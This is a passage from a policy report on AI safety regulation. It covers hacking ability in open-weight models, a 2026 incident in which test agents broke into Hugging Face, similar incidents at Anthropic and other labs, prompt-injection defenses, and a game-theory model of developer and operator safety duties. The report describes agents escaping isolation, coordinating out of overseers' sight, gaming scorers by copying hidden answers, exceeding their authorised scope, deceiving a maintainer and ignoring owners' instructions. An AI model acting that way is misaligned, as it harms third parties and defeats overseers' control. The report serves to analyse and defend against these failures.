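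Models of 6.9 billion parameters are also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. AISI calls the evidence early and the technique's precision unclear. The method also works much better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on enhancing pathogens from the training data with little other loss, but the knowledge needed to attack software is mostly the same knowledge needed to write and repair it. A developer that wants to keep hacking ability from attackers therefore has few options besides not publishing the model.

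Kimi K3 may offer an accidental test of the idea. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 is good at most things but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the collected outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If so, a product-level filter at one company limited what another company's model could learn.

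This explanation does not account for mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the model is far behind there too. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot worked hardest on popular tests. Nobody has published the training data, so the accusation also remains unproven.

### How long the head start lasts

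A hosted safeguard protects against misuse of a given ability only until a model with the same ability and no working safeguard is available to download. AISI calls the time until then an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on the test. Using 2025 data, UK AISI put it at four months on a general index of ability and at up to eight months on the length of task a model can complete. AISI measured hacking separately in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These open models are also much cheaper to run than the closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*,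 so running costs are little obstacle.

Kimi K3 shows why one figure can mislead. On popular benchmarks it scored close to the best Western models, which would suggest almost no gap. In the joint British and American test it did much worse:

- On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved full control of the target. The best closed models did so on 20, on average.
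- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.
- It completed that whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on fewer tasks than the others, which makes its overall score less certain. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way in. Even so, one success in ten matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because an attacker can retry as often as he can pay for the computing, without being suspended.

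The gap for the most dangerous abilities could therefore be longer than a general benchmark suggests. It could also be shorter for an attacker with some expertise, who might train an open model for a specific task. AISI's hacking tests are a better guide than the general index, but neither measures the effect of such training.

Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes the first to break into hospital systems reliably, and that its filters work perfectly. Hospitals start repairing their systems immediately and need six months to finish. If open models lag hosted ones by seven months, one catches up in August, and the hospitals have a month to spare. With a four-month lag, one catches up in May, leaving the hospitals exposed for two months. The filters are worth much more when hospitals start repairs in January than when they start later, so their value depends partly on people outside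 the developer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this short-run case for restricting a model.

A developer that declines to publish its model can't stop a competitor from publishing a similar one. Anthropic's decision about Fable, for example, did not bind Moonshot. For harm from downloaded models, the best achievable model-level work would have to include restraint by every developer able to build such a model, which is much harder to achieve than good data filtering at one company.

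The large American companies are beginning to rate jailbreaks with this in mind. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Its most important score measures what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. The same flaw in an unchanged model could score three out of three on the day of release and zero two years later. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the scale for now.

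Companies could use the same reasoning when they release a model. A developer that finds a new hacking ability in its model could announce, along with its filters, when it expects a downloadable model to have the same ability. Hospitals and software firms would then have a date to work towards.

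## Harm that occurs before or outside any product

Knowing a model's release date helps hospitals and software firms prepare only for harm that comes after release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model connected to tools and left to work through a task on its own. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no customer to protect and no app whose settings anyone could have changed.

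### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The company ran the test in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, to see what the models could do without them.

Some agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI linked the alert to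 the intrusion the next day.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

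Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. Some agents joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, quote one of them: "Peers doing it. We should continue."

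METR's figures deserve more confidence than most company disclosures, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI trained the model or responded to the breach, so the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI alone.

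### What filters and limits could have done

An age check or a break reminder would have done nothing, because there was no user. Limiting the agents' reasoning might have helped, since OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. But only the developer could have set that limit, and it would have cut short the persistence that the test was measuring.

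OpenAI's later tests suggest that its usual filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave agents the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. This could cut the rate at which they attacked systems outside their task to less than 1% of the rate under the sparse instructions used in research tests. Applied to 700 agents, that reduction would still leave about seven.

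OpenAI had deliberately left out these protections, which a customer would have had, because it can't measure what a model does without a filter while the filter is blocking it. Monitoring that only alerts a person doesn't interfere with the measurement. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is probably a generous test, because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made the claim.

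Wren's staff could have done none of this. The harm therefore lies outside P, the set of harms that product-level measures can stop, and one such harm is enough to show that those measures are insufficient. OpenAI's filters would count as product-level measures if the term covered a company's own use of its models, but the harm would still be possible whenever a developer needed to test a model with its filters off.

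### The model-first view has a problem too

People who want most safety effort to go into models can fairly cite this case as support, because no rule on products would have prevented it. They also have to explain why the developer helped cause it despite having full access to the model and plenty of expertise.

Training was part of the cause. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks, and that some of this probing had earned rewards. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer into its submission and got full credit. Better model-level work would have caught and penalised this behaviour, so some of the harm probably lies in M, the set of harms that model-level work can stop. How much is uncertain, because OpenAI says all current frontier models look for unintended ways to earn rewards,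 and nobody knows how far training can remove this behaviour.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether they can trace such behaviour to particular training runs. That would test OpenAI's explanation, though METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

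The test was also faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat, although it is often difficult to tell whether a hacking task is impossible or just very hard.

Faulty isolation, excessive permissions and slow responses are neither product features nor faults in training. Lu and Bengio list ten kinds of failure across this and similar incidents, of which two belong mainly to the model, five to the systems around it and three to both. The count doesn't measure how much each kind mattered, but it suggests that a company could move its whole product budget into training and leave half of these failures unaddressed.

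Lu and Bengio propose combining a separate predictive model with ordinary software. The model, trained to predict the effects of actions rather than to pursue goals of its own, would assess each important action before it happened. The software would then allow the action, block it or ask a person. This would add a different type of protection, which matters because layers that work alike tend to fail together. But the design is still a proposal, and the model would have to predict well enough to recognise an attack that its designers had not imagined.

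### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a government tester

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. In these incidents, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, though Claude had been told in its prompt that they were not.

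The victims had no connection to the tests. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it wrote about the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. That description fits some of the runs better than others:

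- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

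All three had been through Anthropic's safety training, and in four of the six runs a model continued after recognising the facts. The newest model's restraint may mean that training is improving, but it came from a single run in a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

Meta had an incident as well. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says the three companies' cases reportedly involved the same outside tester. If so, a mistake by one tester could expose several developers at once, much as a fault in one model exposes every product built on it. A shared tester would not explain the Hugging Face breach, however, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unsanctioned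 attempt to hack a nonprofit, but does not make clear whether a person directed them.

Testing by governments can cause harm too. Lu and Bengio describe an evaluation in which UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, with the model developer's filters off. One agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept it after someone had identified it as harmful. The maintainer was neither a customer of the model developer nor part of the test.

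The same questions have different answers in each case:

| Case | Age check or break reminder | Output filter | Model-level work | Isolation and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Nothing | Would probably have stopped most of it, but also the measurement | Could have stopped rewarding work outside the task | Failed, after earlier warnings |
| Anthropic's six runs | Nothing | Would have blocked the behaviour, by Anthropic's account | Might have made Opus 4.7 stop | A correct network setting would have prevented them |
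| UK AISI's test | Nothing | Testers had switched it off | Might have taught the agent not to deceive people | A list of permitted sites would have kept it away from strangers |

Good isolation would have been the surest protection in all three cases, but neither a product operator nor a training team would normally be responsible for it.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Its August plan requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work and extends monitoring to training and testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also adding training against unauthorised actions and setting limits on misbehaviour, and it will intervene in a training run that exceeds them.

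Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, adds that the company temporarily halted training.

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new rules, an agent in training that the company had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop for about two and a half hours. Detection worked as planned, but the response seems to have taken far longer than the August plan allowed. A monitor is much less useful if the run continues while people decide what to do, so an automatic stop would have been worth the occasional false alarm.

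OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of agents to try to escape its research environments, and some did. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, and said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

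Outsiders have not confirmed all of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a pilot review that METR and Redwood did earlier in 2026. The review found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

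The number of incidents is also uncertain. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports far more incidents under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims. The figures count different things, and a loss of control does not necessarily mean a successful attack.

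### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Astra was a different model from the one in the 20 September incident.

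GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The July breach is an extreme example of what persistence can lead to, since the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Rewarding only finished work will tend to make this worse.

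Its released predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown related problems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes UK AISI simulations run without OpenAI's standard safeguards. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. It sometimes continued after being told that everything not listed was out of bounds. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, but AISI still counted these actions as failures to follow instructions.

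Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a model-level decision that protected every potential customer. It gave less protection to anyone in Hugging Face's position, because the model still exists and OpenAI is still refining it. The prototype behind the July breach was never going to be released, so a rule on releases would not have applied to it. A developer that holds back a dangerous model still needs to contain it, so some proposed laws would cover internal use.

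### Agents that customers use

Once a company sells an agent, the operator can do much more to prevent harm, because the operator decides what the agent can access. This report counts permission limits as product-level measures because they leave the model's parameters unchanged and apply while someone is using the service. Isolating a developer's test environment works similarly but doesn't protect a service.

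Lu and Bengio recount reports about an Australian who was fourth in the queue for a gym class and asked his AI agent, which ran on Claude, if it could get him a better position. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user had not asked for that and told the agent to undo it, but it could not. A better-trained model might have taken the other customer into account, but allowing the agent to change only its user's own bookings would have protected that customer whatever the model did.

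Daily Caller News Foundation reports two more cases. Meta employees complained that the company's Muse agent had acted unprompted, and one reported that it had read private messages in the Signal app without permission. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed several of the concerning actions to hallucination, meaning the model had made things up. The security company NewCore said that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts, even though one owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own. The attempts exposed no employee data, so the access limits worked even though the instructions had not. NewCore sells protection against such agents, and two agents are a very small sample.

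### Hidden instructions

An agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may find planted instructions there, a problem called prompt injection. The operator could ask the developer to train the model to ignore them. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this training does not reliably work, citing earlier studies. In one study, researchers trained a model to resist planted instructions, and it rejected more than 90% of attacks in a standard test. When they placed it in an agent that could delete user accounts, it obeyed planted requests to delete them 78% of the time. The version without the extra training refused an example request that the trained one carried out.

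The training had apparently taught the model to recognise what attacks usually look like rather than what they are meant to do. Models with this training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the version without it.

Models also take more access than they need even when nobody is attacking them. Li and Zhao cite a study in which leading models completed fewer than 15% of requests using only the access required. They conclude that safety in an agent's actions cannot come from training at all, because the text a model receives does not include what the user has authorised. That goes too far, because the untrained model's refusal also came from its training in the broad sense, and an operator can write the user's limits into the standing instructions. But UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can ignore such limits, so separate software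 should enforce them as well.

Training can reduce how often a model obeys planted instructions, and permissions can limit the loss each time it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that Wren lets its character buy things, and its users come across 100,000 web pages with planted instructions to buy a $200 gift card. If the model obeys one time in 100, users lose $200,000. Training that cuts this rate to one in 500 reduces the loss to $40,000. A software limit of $20 per purchase, on its own, reduces it to $20,000, even if every blocked purchase becomes a $20 one. The two together reduce it to $4,000.

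Wren can set the limit without waiting for the developer. It could also require a parent's approval for anything the fifteen-year-old's companion tries to buy, if Wren knows her age.

Permissions are harder to set for a general assistant because someone has to decide in advance what it may do. Li and Zhao list this among their open problems. Hardly anyone setting up an assistant would think to forbid it from cancelling strangers' gym classes. A rule that the agent must ask before doing anything it cannot undo would have covered that case without anyone foreseeing it, but the user would have to answer more questions.

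## How a rule on one company changes another's effort

Wren could cap its character's purchases tomorrow. If a law required every companion app to do so, the developer of the underlying model would have less reason to train it to resist planted instructions. Laufer and colleagues study this kind of reaction in their game between a developer, an operator and a regulator. PNAS published their paper on 20 July 2026. Press coverage included Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, but that headline is true of only some weak rules.

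### The game with numbers

The simplest version, in Laufer and colleagues' draft of March 2025, treats safety as a single number. The developer moves first and raises the model's safety from zero to b0. The operator then raises the product's safety to b1, which can't be lower than b0. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × b1, and the developer receives a share d of it. Each company's cost grows with the square of the distance it covers, so going twice as far costs four times as much. Their profits are:

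- Developer: d·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- Operator: (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The operator earns 0.5 for each extra unit of safety, and adding an amount x costs it x². It stops at x = 0.25, where adding slightly more would cost as much as it earned. The developer has the same costs and revenue share, so it also adds 0.25. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

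Now the regulator requires the product, but not the model, to reach 0.49, just below the level the companies had reached. The operator will bring the product to 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, because it would still earn 0.005, which is better than leaving the market. So the developer does nothing, which loses it 0.005 of revenue but saves its whole cost of 0.0625, and it earns 0.245. Laufer calls this free-riding.

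| Rule | Model's safety (b0) | Product's safety (b1) | Developer earns | Operator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product floor of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Product floor of 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Model floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Model floor of 0.5 and product floor of 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

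Laufer and colleagues work out the cases with no rule and with both floors. The other rows are calculations from their formulas, with the revenue split fixed at half each.

### Which weak rules backfire

A rule backfires if it leaves the product less safe than no rule would. With a product floor below 0.50, a developer that withdraws completely earns half the floor and pays nothing. It earns 0.1875 without the rule, so it withdraws once the floor exceeds 0.375. Product-only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore backfire, and lower ones change nothing. The loss is largest at the bottom of the range, where safety falls by almost a quarter, from 0.50 to just over 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the two companies share revenue, and the endpoints here follow from a step in their proof.

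The range of floors that backfire depends on how the revenue is split. Under the same formulas, if the developer keeps a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. If it keeps four fifths, floors from about 0.30 to 0.50 do.

In the paper's example of a 0.49 floor, the companies also renegotiate their split once they know the rule, choosing the one that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share rises to nearly 88% and the operator's profit falls to zero. But the developer cuts its effort only from 0.25 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls by 2% to 0.49. The example is therefore much better evidence about who pays for a weak rule than about how much danger the rule creates.

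Setting floors for both companies can still backfire. With a floor of 0.1 for the model and 0.45 for the product, the developer cuts its effort to 0.1 and the product drops to 0.45. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the game, because the operator always builds on whatever the developer supplies.

To avoid the range where a floor backfires, a regulator would need to know how safe the products would be without the rule, and that level changes. Suppose it sets a product floor of 0.80, which raises safety from 0.50 to 0.80. Better tools then halve both companies' costs. Without the rule, they would now reach 1.0, but with the floor in place the developer does better by withdrawing, and the product stays at 0.80, so the rule now makes it less safe. Regular reviews of the floor would help, though a company that expects its progress to raise next year's floor has a reason to go slowly.

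### Strict rules on the product alone

In the game, a product floor of 1.0 with no rule on the developer makes the product as safe as the pair of floors in the last row of the table does. The game therefore doesn't quite support Yildirim's claim, in a summary of the study, that true safety requires strict rules that also bind model developers.

The operator makes no profit, so one unexpected bill would push it out of the market. The developer puts less effort into safety than it would with no rule, unless the safety floor for the product is above about 0.93, nearly twice the unregulated level. With a floor of 0.60, the product is 20% safer than with no rule, but the model is about 80% less safe.

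Laufer and colleagues measure success by the product's safety, so they don't count the fall in the model's safety against the rule. It should count when the model harms people outside a product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no operator to raise their safety to a required minimum, and neither does a model that someone downloads and runs at home. A strict rule on products could make Wren safer for the girl while leaving people harmed outside products with less protection than before.

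### A promise the companies can't make alone

Both companies are better off with floors of 0.5 and 1.0 than with no rules, but they wouldn't reach those levels through a voluntary agreement. Suppose they make one and the developer does its part. The operator then earns 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25, so it breaks the promise, and the developer is left with 0.125. The developer expects this and doesn't make the investment, so both end up with 0.1875. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by breaking an agreement, so both break it and end up worse off than if they had kept it.

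A floor for each company makes the promises credible, so Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device. They suggest this may explain why some firms openly ask for regulation. In this example, each company would pay up to 0.0625 for the rule.

Floors of 0.5 and 1.0 maximise the two companies' combined profit, but they aren't necessarily best for the public, because that profit leaves out harms such as deaths and hospital hacks. The regulator could raise the floors to 0.75 and 1.5, triple the unregulated levels, before either company earned less than it did without rules. Past 2.0, at least one of them would quit.

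If one company does both jobs, the dilemma disappears because it has nobody to pass the work to. It keeps all the revenue from each improvement, so by the same formulas it chooses 0.5 for the model and 1.0 for the product with no rule, and a product floor below 1.0 has no effect on it. This is roughly OpenAI's position with ChatGPT, but not with an operator like Wren. Even with such an operator, a developer that has its own app on the same model has more to lose by neglecting the model than one without. If the regulator set a floor for Wren just below the level Wren had already reached, a developer with its own app would cut its effort by a third instead of withdrawing completely.

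### How much depends on the assumptions

The backfire result holds only if the market pays for safety. Laufer and colleagues point out that a rule cannot backfire if companies would otherwise invest only in performance, because there is no safety to lose. Companion apps may be close to that case, since chatbots that made users feel guilty about leaving got them to send many more messages. If safety earned nothing, a product floor of 0.49 would raise it from zero to 0.49, as long as the operator had enough other revenue to pay for it. The argument that a weak rule is worse than none is therefore least convincing where companies neglect safety most. Those companies would also gain nothing from committing to more safety, so they would probably oppose strict floors instead of asking for them.

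The game also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. Laufer's own example, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, does not fit this assumption well. A medical software firm builds a tool on a general model to summarise doctors' notes. The developer decides on training, general testing and documentation, while the firm handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. He adds that the firm cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from the model. If so, the firm can't make up for a careless developer, however much it spends.

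This could make things worse or better than in the game. If the law lets the firm comply by adding filters, the inherited weakness stays. But if the law sets a test that no product can pass with a bad model, the developer has to supply a good one or lose the customer. That happens on a small scale with the floor of 0.60, where the developer contributes 0.05 only because the operator would otherwise leave the market. A regulator could use this deliberately by testing products for faults that only training can fix.

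Enforcement in the game is perfect, so every company meets its floor or quits. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator will ignore a 0.49 floor. By the same formulas, the developer halves its effort to 0.125, whether or not the operator then complies. The product reaches 0.49 if the operator complies and 0.375 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.43, which is worse than with perfect enforcement or no rule.

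Most of the paper's analysis has a single operator, but a developer's customers may include many that a given law does not cover. Suppose Wren and a tutoring app rent the same model and each pays the developer half its revenue. With no rules, the developer invests 0.50, because it earns from both, and both products reach 0.75. A regulator then sets a floor of 0.70 for companion apps only. The developer cuts its effort to 0.25, Wren makes up the difference to reach the floor, and the tutoring app falls to 0.50. The tutoring app, which the rule does not cover, loses five times as much safety as Wren. This example extends the paper's formulas and is not one of its results.

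Competition and better contracts would weaken all of these effects. Laufer compares a rule on AI products to one that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but leaves their suppliers alone, so the suppliers take less care. A restaurant that keeps finding bad meat can switch suppliers, but the game has only one developer. Wren and that developer could still agree on a contract. With a floor of 0.60, Wren would save about 0.18 if the developer returned to its old effort of 0.25, which would cost the developer only 0.06. Both would gain if Wren paid the developer any amount between those two to make that effort.

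That deal would work only if Wren could tell whether the model was safer, and small operators usually can't. A bank might insist on audit rights, while a companion start-up will probably accept the developer's standard terms. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain only over how to split revenue, and leave richer contracts, fixed prices and competition to later work. Fixed prices matter because Wren pays for access to an API. If the fee didn't depend on how safe Wren was, the developer in the game would have no reason to invest in safety even without a rule, so a weak product floor could not reduce its investment.

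### Liability instead of a floor

Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game doesn't show whether governments should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. The choice matters because the free-riding depends on the rule setting a fixed target.

Suppose that, instead of setting a floor, the law makes the operator pay for harm, and each unit of safety saves the operator 0.2 in damages. The operator now gains 0.7 from each extra unit, so it adds 0.35 instead of 0.25, whatever the developer does. The developer stays at 0.25 because cutting its effort would make the final product less safe and reduce its revenue, as it would with no law. The product reaches 0.60, the same as with a floor of 0.60, but the developer contributes 0.25 of that instead of 0.05. In this version of the game, liability on the operator alone doesn't backfire.

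Which company pays the damages also makes no difference to the product's safety. If the developer pays, it invests 0.35 and the operator adds 0.25. If they split the damages equally, each contributes 0.30. The total is 0.60 every time. This result depends on both companies having the same costs. If the developer could add safety at half the operator's cost, the product would reach 0.95 with the developer liable and only 0.85 with the operator liable. The law should then make the developer pay a larger share of the damages. It should do so even if their costs are equal when lawmakers care about the model's safety outside the product.

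In practice, a small operator can't pay more than it has, so a firm with $1 million has no more reason to fear a $50 million judgment than a $1 million one. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If Wren is the only company liable, it has too little reason to prevent its worst harms, and the family of a girl who dies may collect almost nothing. Making the developer liable as well gives the family someone who can pay. The developer might require Wren to reimburse it, but that clause would be worth little once Wren ran out of money, so the developer would still have a reason to check which firms it supplies and how they use the model.

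Under shared liability, it can be hard to work out who caused what. The hidden flaw may be in the model, the instruction that exposed it may be Wren's, and neither company has the other's records. *Raine* may not help much, because OpenAI was both developer and operator, and the Character.AI case may not either, because the companies agreed to settle. Until a court divides the blame between a developer and an unrelated operator, each can plausibly hope that the other will pay, which weakens both companies' incentive to work on safety.

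### What evidence would settle it

Laufer and colleagues support their results with proofs and simulations but do not test them against data, and they consider it prohibitively hard to measure the effect of every regulatory option. In the later version of the game, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, they solved 49,686 cases with different floors and revenue splits, and found backfiring under all three ways of bargaining that they tried. The result is therefore robust within the game, but it does not show how often real rules fall in the range where they backfire.

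OpenAI warned that some firms using its gpt-oss models would need their own safeguards. This looks like free-riding, but nothing suggests that a law binding those firms prompted the warning. OpenAI also offers operators a free classifier and draft policies, which adds to its safety effort rather than reducing it. A developer might give such help out of concern, or because operators who face new rules prefer to buy from a supplier that helps them comply.

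A better test would follow one developer before and after a law that bound only its customers. Researchers could compare how safely its models behaved without any operator's safeguards, since a decline would be the first sign that the developer had reduced its own safety effort. They could also check whether new contracts moved safety duties to operators. Models change every few months for other reasons, but researchers could partly account for this by comparing, on the same models, subjects that the law covers with subjects that it doesn't.

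The game also ends after one law, but legislatures can pass more. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers whether weak rules make stronger ones easier to pass or lead legislators to decide they have already done enough, and finds the evidence unclear. A weak product rule that reduced safety somewhat for two years might still be worth having if it led to good rules for both companies.

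The profits in the table are a reason to doubt that it would. The developer earns 0.245 with the weak product floor and 0.25 with floors on both companies, so it would gain almost nothing from the better law. It earns 0.414 when a strict floor falls on the operator alone. A developer that lobbied purely for profit would support strict rules that applied only to other companies. The operator has the most to gain from a rule on its supplier, but an operator like Wren is unlikely to employ a lobbyist.

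## How current laws divide the duty

Legislators have mostly written separate laws for firms that offer chatbots to the public, such as Wren, and firms that train the largest models. In the United States nearly all of these are state laws, so Wren's legal duties to a girl in Seattle differ from its duties to a girl in Albany.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Article 47 | Operators of AI companions | Since 2025 |
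| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Since January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Providers of those services | Since 15 July 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's Article 48 | Operators of most conversational AI, for users under 18 | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Operators of companion chatbots, for users under 18 | Mostly from 1 July 2027 |
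| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Model developers, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | From the start of 2027 |

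### What operators owe every user

New York's Article 47 and California's *SB 243* have much in common, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to a crisis service. New York also requires a notice at least every three hours that the companion is not human, according to *New York AI Companion Models* by PlainStamp, a small compliance tracker. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Wren advertises an artificial friend, so it might never have to show the notice to an adult in California.

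An early version of SB 243 included outside audits. Lawmakers replaced them with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters because of these changes.

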